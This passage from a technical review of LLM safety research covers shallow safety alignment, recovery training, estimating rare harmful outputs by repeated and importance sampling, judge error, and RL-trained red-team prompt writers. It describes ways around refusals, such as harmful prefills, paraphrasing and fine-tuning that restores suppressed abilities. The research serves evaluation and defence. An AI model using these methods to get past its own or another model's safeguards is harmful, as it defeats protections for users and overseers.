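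| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons adjusted | Share of DPO's reduction | Four groups adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |

The rest came from small shifts in activity across the whole network. Some value vectors point towards toxicity and others away from it. A neuron's activity can also be slightly negative, which makes the neuron subtract its value vector instead of adding it. These two distinctions give four groups of neurons. DPO lowered the activity of neurons with toxic vectors and raised the activity of those with anti-toxic vectors, whether that activity was initially positive or negative.

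Adjusting all four groups of neurons together reproduced at least 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in every model. In two models it reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because it left out the neurons that DPO had shifted toward toxicity. Just under half of all neurons contributed more to toxicity after DPO than before.

The researchers also imitated DPO without any training. They changed the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction that reduces toxicity. This worked at least as well as DPO in all four models but slightly lowered text quality.

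Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. Their measurements support a diffuse mechanism, but they didn't test whether random disruptions restore toxicity. The four neuron groups also depend on treating toxicity as one direction. When the researchers split it into three directions in GPT-2, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another.

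### Safety training and the first few tokens

Another line of research asks where along a response the training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers. At each position $k$ in an answer, they calculated

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{pretrained}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

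Researchers measured how much the safety-trained model's next-token probabilities differ from the pretrained model's, given the request and the harmful answer so far. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. They call this shallow safety alignment. Both chat models had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference fine-tuning, so the pattern can't be attributed to either one alone.

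The first few tokens matter so much because refusals nearly always open with a stock phrase. Llama 2 7B chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model that has only been pretrained tends to stay safe after such an opening. When the researchers started the response with "I apologize, but I cannot", pretrained Llama 2 responded harmfully 2.1% of the time instead of 68.6%, and pretrained Gemma 1.0% instead of 85.4%. Training that does little more than make the opening phrase likely can therefore make a model look safe in ordinary tests.

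Suppose a model opens its response to some request in a harmful way half the time, and 90% of those responses go on to give a full harmful answer, so its failure probability is 45%. If training cuts the chance of a harmful opening to 0.1% and changes nothing else, the failure probability drops to 0.09%, but 90% of the responses with a harmful opening still go on to give a full harmful answer. The chat models that Qi and colleagues tested behaved much like this, with a rate of harmful responses near zero from a normal start and more than 50% once a harmful answer had begun.

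Ordinary training data contain very little that would correct this. People who write example answers don't begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, the model trains on its own responses. Once nearly all of them open with a refusal, the reward model hardly ever scores one that starts with harmful content, even if new responses are sampled throughout training. This coverage gap is within the response, so it would exist even if the training prompts covered every subject.

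### Why later tokens change less

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Autoregressive consistency is their term for a language model's tendency to continue a response the way it began. Strictly defined, it means that after some position in a response, the pretrained model gives each actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small.

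The argument is that when a model is almost certain of the next token, as it might be after "I cannot fulfill your", a small change to its weights barely affects the probabilities at that position. The training signal in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO therefore comes mainly from the early tokens, where the model is still uncertain. If the training steps are few and small enough, this remains true throughout training, and the probabilities of later tokens end up close to where they started.

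The proof assumes much more certainty about the next token than real models have. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token in refusals and harmful answers. These rose sharply after the first few tokens, as the explanation predicts, but only to around 0.5. The bound on how far a position can change is proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, which is 0.14 when the model is 99% certain and 1 when it is 50% certain. At 50%, the bound is no tighter than the limit for a model with no certainty at all. The researchers accept that their measurements support only a "soft" version of the assumption. The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it for these models.

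*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different explanation for the same pattern. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive a stronger training signal, whether the method is supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or DPO. Training on refusals whose later tokens are hard to predict could distinguish the two explanations. If autoregressive consistency is the cause, the model should change much more at those later positions.

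### Training that reaches further into the response

The most direct remedy is to train on the missing cases. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and mixed them with ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. When given the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B chat continued harmfully 42% to 57% of the time before this training and 3% to 5% afterward. The training also reduced harmful responses from 54.9% to 11.3% when the researchers varied the sampling settings. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

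Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is an incomplete goal because a response can also turn harmful in the middle of a refusal. They gave Llama 2 7B chat three kinds of further training and measured how often it continued a harmful answer. The ranges cover 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text.

| Further training | Harm starts at the beginning | Harm starts within a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
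| Recovery from a harmful beginning | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from harm at any point | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Recovery training transfers to some extent, but it works best on the kind of failure in the training data. Even then, the model continued harmfully about one time in five after a harmful beginning of 100 tokens.

Changing the order of the training data can also help. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, ranked preference pairs by difficulty. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's response is already closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. They trained with DPO in three stages from easy to hard, gradually adding harder pairs within each stage. After each stage, they made the current model the new reference model for the KL penalty.

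To see how far into a response the effect reached, they measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe response became:

$$\delta(t)=\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The total over the response was about three times as large as with standard DPO. At positions 20 to 100, the average rose from 3.3 to 9.0, so a typical unsafe token became about 8,000 times less likely, compared with 27 times under standard DPO. Even a 27-fold reduction is substantial that far into a response, which suggests that shallowness is a matter of degree and that DPO on complete unsafe responses isn't always very shallow. The measure doesn't show where the lost probability went.

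On three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, the average rate of harmful responses was 23.5% with standard DPO and 9.9% with the staged method. Resetting the penalty after each stage, which lets the model move further from where it began, explains only part of the difference. An existing three-stage method that also resets the penalty but shuffles the pairs within each stage averaged about 19%.

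Kumar and colleagues also sorted the requests by type of harm. After standard DPO, the harmful response rate was 29.7% for types that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts and 16.5% for the more common types. This is consistent with thin coverage leaving more failures behind, although the rarer types may simply be harder. The staged method reduced the two rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. All three models had 8 or 9 billion parameters. Their built-in refusals were disabled before training, which adjusted only a small set of added weights.

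### Checking the response as it grows

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) intervenes while the model writes, without changing its weights. Chat software puts a special marker before each of the assistant's turns, and refusal training teaches the model to assess the request at that point. The researchers found that repeating the marker partway through a response prompts the model to assess the request again. In one version, the software repeats the marker at intervals, lets the model write a few tokens on a separate branch, and stops the response if that branch is a refusal. In the other, the software decides whether to stop by applying a linear probe to the model's running state at the marker.

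In tests on Gemma 2 9B with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already written, the unmodified model refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time, depending on the set of requests. A copy trained on recovery examples refused 47% to 61% of the time, the version with the separate branch 79% to 94%, and the probe at least 99.7%. The probe stayed close to 100% at up to 2,500 tokens in every open model tested. On eight sets of harmless prompts, it wrongly flagged at most 1.8%.

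The probe's success means that the model's internal state clearly signals harm even while the model is writing a harmful answer. The method interrupts such answers but doesn't make them less likely to begin, and users may see some harmful text before the answer is cut off. It also works only if the operator controls the software, because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove the check.

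*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment before it replies. The model's token probabilities differ from those of a version without this training throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and the difference fades in the reply. The decision still comes early, but it no longer depends on a few opening words.

### Suppressed or removed

Researchers often say that safety training suppresses harmful capabilities without removing them. The formula for the optimum of the RLHF objective predicts this, but the prediction has to be tested on any given model, and some of the published support is indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) infers this suppression from studies of reasoning, which found that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses its existing abilities but doesn't add new ones.

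Retraining experiments give more direct evidence. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on summaries of everyday conversations, and its rate of harmful responses to direct requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The model can't have learned to answer harmful requests from those summaries, so it must have kept the ability. The same training raised Gemma's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so the suppression was evidently firmer in that model. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) makes this kind of test a standard for judging training methods, checking whether an unwanted behaviour returns after further training on reasoning problems.

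Models that behave equally safely can also differ inside. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) exposed some small Qwen models to 1,000 harmful examples, then gave these and unexposed models the same safety training. Both groups then gave almost no harmful responses on HarmBench. The researchers translated the models' internal states into words as the models answered dangerous requests. The exposed models generally had slightly more words for harmful goals and methods among their top 20 candidates, with an average difference of at most 0.106 words. They also became unsafe sooner when the researchers later trained both groups on harmful examples. The safety training was supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to preference fine-tuning.

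Safety training does change something important inside the model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. Setting these weights to zero, about one in 100,000 of the model's weights or fewer, sharply reduced harmful responses in models of up to 32 billion parameters, even when the researchers had also disabled refusals. The weights they found using malware requests also mattered for hate speech and other kinds of harm.

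This separation was much weaker in pretrained models. Across checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B, it emerged gradually and was clearest after preference fine-tuning. Safety training apparently reorganised the model so that harmful answers depended on a small, distinct set of weights. This is compatible with the scattered changes that DPO makes, because the weights that harmful answers depend on need not be the ones that training changed. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

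The evidence that harmful abilities survive preference fine-tuning is fairly strong for several small models. It is much less clear that these abilities cause the rare failures in normal use, since most of the experiments intervene in the model, retrain it or start the response for it. A more direct test would draw a very large number of ordinary responses, collect the few harmful ones, and check whether they began with an unusual opening or with unusually active toxic neurons.

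### How far the results extend to larger models

Even among small models, findings from one often don't hold in another. Toxic neurons accounted for almost a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium but only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The benefit of the staged curriculum also varied with model size. In a single run at each size, it cut harmful responses by 1.6 percentage points in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 29 points in one with 8 billion.

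The GPT-2 results are a particularly poor guide to chatbots. GPT-2 only continues text, its DPO training targeted only toxic language, and the tuned model still had an average toxicity score of 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. A large chatbot has to recognise many kinds of harmful request and has had far more safety training.

The weakness beyond the first few tokens shows in a model's behaviour, so it has been easier to check in larger models. Zhang and colleagues found it in OpenAI's open gpt-oss and in Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's 2025 model. Claude kept refusing further into a harmful answer than the open models did, but it refused less than 25% of the time once 100 tokens of the answer were in place. With the repeated marker, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

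Those models are more than a year old. Many newer ones reason at length before they answer, so their first tokens are neither a refusal nor an answer. A measurement that starts at the first token of the reply would miss part of the decision whether to refuse. Outsiders can't repeat the per-token comparison on the leading closed models, because it requires probabilities from both the safety-trained model and the pretrained model, which companies generally don't release.

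## Repeated sampling and the estimation of rare failures

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can estimate its failure probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting the harmful responses. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the rarer the failures, the more samples it takes.

### How many samples a rare failure needs

If each response to a prompt is harmful with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one harmful response in $n$ independent samples is

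$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, 1,000 samples have about a 10% chance of containing at least one failure, and 10,000 samples have a 63% chance. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 samples.

A tester who sees no failures in $n$ samples can use the same formula to bound the failure probability $p$. The upper bound is the largest $p$ that would still give no failures 5% of the time. It solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$ and is about $3/n$. So after 10,000 safe responses, the tester can rule out only failure probabilities above about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Ruling out anything above one in a million takes about three million responses without a failure.

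Estimating the probability of a failure takes more samples than detecting one, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures observed. With 100 failures, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, observing 100 failures takes about a million samples for a single prompt.

### The same request 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 313 plainly harmful requests with no manipulative framing from the StrongREJECT test set. They drew 10,000 responses to each request from five open chat models at temperature 1. A small language model trained as a judge scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and responses scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful. For comparison, the researchers took each model's single response to each request at temperature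 0.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response: one response at temperature 0 | 10,000 responses at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are percentages of requests that drew at least one harmful response, so a request that drew a single harmful response in 10,000 counts the same as one that drew 5,000. The models' ranking can also depend on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B initially failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but on more once the researchers had sampled over 1,000 responses to each request.

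The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of samples, but temperature probably explains little of the gap. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between single responses at temperature 0 (16.4% harmful) and single sampled responses (14.1%) across its experiments. The paper also tracked how failures accumulate when someone repeats a request. The table shows the share of 100 HarmBench requests that drew at least one harmful response at temperature 1.

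| Model | 1 sample | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B with recovery training | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The rise is slow, so the probability of failure must vary by several orders of magnitude between requests, from those that fail on most attempts to those that fail less than once in a thousand. If every request had the same 12% chance of drawing a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B, 72% of them would have done so within ten samples and nearly all within 100. Instead, each tenfold increase in samples added 15 to 25 percentage points.

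The last two models had extra protection. Circuit breakers, a form of training, disrupt a model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful content. The recovery training by Qi and colleagues teaches a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Both models failed on far fewer requests than Llama-3.1-8B, but the number still grew as requests were repeated.

All of these models are small and open, and none of the tests included the filters that a chatbot service can put around its model. The requests were openly harmful, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary questions get harmful answers.

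### Importance sampling

Ten thousand responses to each of 313 requests make over three million responses per model. Importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events, can get by with far fewer. Angell and colleagues draw the responses from a helper, a modified copy of the tested model that fails much more often, and then correct for the difference. The estimated failure probability is

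$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the helper's responses, $q$ and $\pi$ give their probabilities under the helper and the tested model, respectively, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. The fraction is the response's weight, which is small when the helper is much more likely than the tested model to produce that response.

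Suppose the tested model has only one harmful response, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the helper gives that response 20% of the time. Its weight is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 samples from the helper will be harmful, so their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability, 0.0001. The typical error is about 9%. Five hundred samples from the tested model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful responses, and reducing the typical error to 9% would take about 1.25 million samples.

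Savings in practice are much smaller, because harmful responses come in many versions and the helper may favour different ones from the tested model. Suppose the tested model gives harmful response A once in 100,000 samples and harmful response B nine times in 100,000, while the helper gives A 20% of the time and B only once in 10,000. In about 95% of runs, 500 samples from the helper will include A but not B, and the estimate will be about a tenth of the true value. In the other 5%, B will appear with a weight of 0.9, and the estimate will be about 18 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but any single run will be far off.

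The helper therefore has to stay fairly close to the tested model. Angell and colleagues varied the strength of the modification and ran an automatic search on a tenth of the requests to pick the version expected to give the least variable estimates. The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for excessive agreement with the user and made-up facts, two faults that appear on harmless prompts, and it helped most where the fault was rarest.

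The comparison does not validate the smallest estimates, because it left out requests where ordinary sampling had found no failure. Ordinary sampling is also imprecise near its limit. One harmful response in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true failure probability between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. Some importance-sampling estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and at that level there is no independent check on whether the helper produced the right kinds of harmful response. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed chatbots.

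### The effect of harmless rewording

Cheaper estimates made it practical to test how much a failure probability depends on the exact words of a request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a 2025 model from xAI, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without asking it to make them more effective. (It refused to paraphrase the other four, which concerned biological hazards.)

Rewording a question could greatly raise the estimated probability of failure. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability on the same question rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

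Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, so the researchers checked them with ordinary sampling. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 responses each to the original and to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. From the original to the paraphrase, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

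Some of the paraphrases also softened the request. One turned a plan to beat up a neighbour into a question about physically confronting him, and an answer to that may well be less harmful. But most of the published examples keep the meaning, and softening can hardly explain changes of five or six orders of magnitude. Finding no harmful responses to one wording is therefore weak evidence about the many other ways people might ask for the same thing, even before anyone deliberately searches for one that elicits harm.

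### Estimating how often a rare input occurs

Earlier work treats the prompt, rather than the response, as random. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran models at temperature 0, so that each prompt had one output, and estimated the probability that a randomly drawn prompt would lead to a particular output token.

The researchers used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and eight artificial sources of prompts, such as random tokens from Python code. To learn the true probabilities of output tokens, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each combination of model and source. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and limited every estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

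The most accurate methods used importance sampling over prompts. They searched for prompts that produced the token and weighted each one by how likely it was to occur. Another method split each recorded internal state of the model into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate, partly because the two parts don't vary independently, but it doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the token.

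That advantage matters when the search is hard. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate, because all codes are about equally likely.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the search often fails in practice too, so importance sampling estimates a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. Their method moves through the model's internal states in stages. It estimates the chance of getting part of the way to the rare output, then the chance of getting further from there, and multiplies the results. For example, nine stages with a chance of one in ten each give an estimate of one in a billion.

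When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this staged method beat the recombination of internal states in two of the three models and roughly tied in the third. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety test. The results of both studies are still hard to apply to chatbots, because a harmful response is rarely a single token and nobody can specify the distribution of real prompts as exactly as these methods require.

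### Forecasting the worst prompt in a large deployment

A developer might test thousands of prompts before a release, and users then send billions. If 1% of the test prompts have a failure probability above 10%, the chance that at least one of 500 new prompts does is $1-0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. Angell and colleagues made fairly accurate forecasts of this kind for held-out paraphrases. But because the calculation relies on the fraction observed in the test, it gives a chance of zero if no test prompt had a failure probability above 10%, however many prompts users send.

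Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, the researchers assume that

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big)=A+B\log n$$

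where $A$ and $B$ are constants. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values of a random quantity approach one of three mathematical shapes, and this straight line corresponds to the one called Gumbel. The researchers fit it to the ten highest values in the test.

Every tenfold increase in $n$ shrinks the logarithm of $1/Q$ by the same factor. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast shrinks it by another third for each further tenfold increase in $n$.

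| One prompt in | Has a failure probability above | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Testing 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably have shown no failures here, but a million prompts are forecast to include one on which the model fails about once in 15 attempts.

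Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Repeated sampling would have taken too much computation, so their main experiments used the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts for two Claude models and the two pretrained models they were built from.

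The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was that close 86% of the time. The misses could be very large, and the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

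A model can give the same dangerous information in many different wordings, so the probability of one fixed sentence can be far below the probability of failure. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the responses that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the highest rate among the prompts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether that rate would exceed 50%.

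The forecasts of the worst prompt extended only to 90,000 prompts, so applying them to billions assumes that the straight line continues for at least four more orders of magnitude. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Developers can take test prompts from past traffic, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but attackers change their prompts once they learn what works.

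### Training a model to fail predictably

The straight line can fail even when test and deployment prompts come from the same source. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably include no prompts that use the trick, so the line will describe only the other prompts. Among a million prompts from users, about 100 will use it. A better way of fitting the line wouldn't help, because a test without such prompts contains no information about the trick.

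In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

Their remedy is to change the model so that the forecast works. They tested it mainly on a game in which the model must never reveal a password given in its instructions. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts at random into a small set and a large one, used the small set to forecast the highest leak probabilities in the large one, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. A KL penalty kept the model's other behaviour close to the original.

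A model can also become more predictable by becoming more likely to fail. In a run with a fixed split and no safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability on new passwords rose from about 11% to over 50%. In the main method, a prompt's score therefore affects the training only when the adjustment would lower that prompt's risk.

With this restriction, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, so a typical error was nearly eight times smaller. Training that only minimised the leak probability reduced the squared error less than sixfold. Both kinds of training made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely, so the gain in predictability didn't reduce safety.

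The benefit was much smaller on the toxic WildChat prompts. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. Earlier runs on these prompts had ruined the models' replies because they applied the KL penalty at the wrong position in the response.

The training score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters and found 388 leaks before training and none afterwards. This is good evidence that the model did not learn to leak the password later, because a leaked password is easy to recognise. Harm in general cannot be scored exactly, and a model trained against an imperfect judge may learn to produce harm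 that the judge misses.

### When the judge fails more often than the model

At very low failure rates, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful responses, $r$ the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

$$p_{\text{measured}}=rp+f(1-p)$$

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use this formula at Pinterest, where a language model labels users' posts. The table applies the formula to a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000. Such a judge would be very good by current standards.

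| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged responses that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 92% |
| 0.0001% | 0.10% | 99.9% |

Below about 0.1%, the measured rate mostly reflects the judge and hardly changes when the model gets safer.

Counting a request as a failure if the judge flags any of 10,000 responses magnifies the effect of judge errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. A false-alarm rate of 2 in 100,000, spread evenly over the requests, would produce Olmo-3-7B's entire 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% would require a rate about seven times as high. Angell and colleagues acknowledge judge error as a limitation, and their percentages may well be too high.

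Beyer and colleagues had two people read 400 responses that the same StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful. They agreed with 59% of the judge's verdicts on responses at temperature 0, and with 54% in cases where the judge had flagged only one of many sampled responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses that the judge had flagged, many of which people considered harmless. Most of these responses came from manipulated prompts, which often produce garbled text, so the judge may do better on plain requests.

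A request with several flagged responses is more likely to have produced at least one harmful response than a request with only one. If 54% of flagged responses are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five flagged responses is harmful is 98%. The errors are probably not fully independent, though, because a feature of the request that causes one false flag may cause others.

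In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of judge matters. They sent each of 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B chat 100 times at temperature 0.8.

| Judge | Requests that failed with one response | Requests that failed with 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
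| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | Not measured | About 42% |

The search for refusal phrases counted any response without one as a successful attack, including incoherent text that repeated words from the request. But even a 42% failure rate is a large increase for a model that failed on none of the requests when asked once. So repeated sampling uncovers real failures, though fewer than the automatic judges count.

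False alarms cause especially large errors in importance sampling. In the example with one harmful response, that response had a weight of 0.0005. A refusal has a much larger weight because the tested model refuses more often than the helper. If the tested model refuses 99.99% of the time and the helper 80%, the weight is about 1.25. One refusal wrongly flagged as harmful among 500 samples would then add 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true failure probability.

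If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned around:

$$p=\frac{p_{\text{measured}}-f}{r-f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction of this kind with confidence intervals, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set from a judge. When failures are rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the judge's false-alarm rate, $f$. Suppose the measured rate is 0.19% and the judge catches 90% of failures. The true rate is 0.1% if $f$ is 0.1%, but only 0.045% if $f$ is 0.15%. The $3/n$ rule also applies to the judge, so showing that $f$ is below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 responses that people have confirmed as safe, none of which the judge flags.

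It is often easier to have people read everything the judge flags. If the judge flags 0.1% of a million responses, they have 1,000 to read, and they don't need to know $f$. Their review removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the judge missed.

Automated judges can also miss many failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for AI agents that carry out transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people had identified, and it flagged nothing in one set of conversations. If a tester knew that a judge caught 20% of failures, zero flags in 10,000 responses would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 15 in 10,000, five times the limit for a judge that catches every failure. Without human labels, zero flags set no limit on the true rate, because the judge could be missing every failure.

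## Automated search for prompts that draw harmful responses

Automated search looks for new prompts on which a model fails, whereas repeated sampling measures how often the model fails on prompts that a tester already has. Usually, one language model writes test prompts, the target model responds, and a judge scores the responses. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores as rewards to train the first model to write prompts that draw more harmful responses.

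### Training one model to test another

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tried several versions of this search at DeepMind. Their target was a 280-billion-parameter chatbot guided by a hand-written prompt, with no preference fine-tuning. The judge was a smaller model that estimated the probability that a reply was offensive. It was trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a dataset of conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots.

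The first version involved no training. The same underlying language model continued a text that began "List of questions to ask someone" until it had written 500,000 different questions. The judge flagged 18,444 (3.7%) of the chatbot's replies.

To get more failures per question, the researchers showed the question writer examples of questions that had worked, and in another version they fine-tuned it on such questions. Reinforcement learning went furthest. It started from the fine-tuned writer and gave each question the reward

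$$-\log(1-r)$$

where $r$ is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is about 0.1 when $r$ is 10%, 2.3 when it is 90% and 4.6 when it is 99%. Any text without a question mark got −3. A KL penalty kept the writer close to its starting point, as in preference fine-tuning.

With the weakest of the three penalties the researchers tried, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because training had converged on variations of "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as the ones people had written for BAD.

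### Why the search settles on a few prompts

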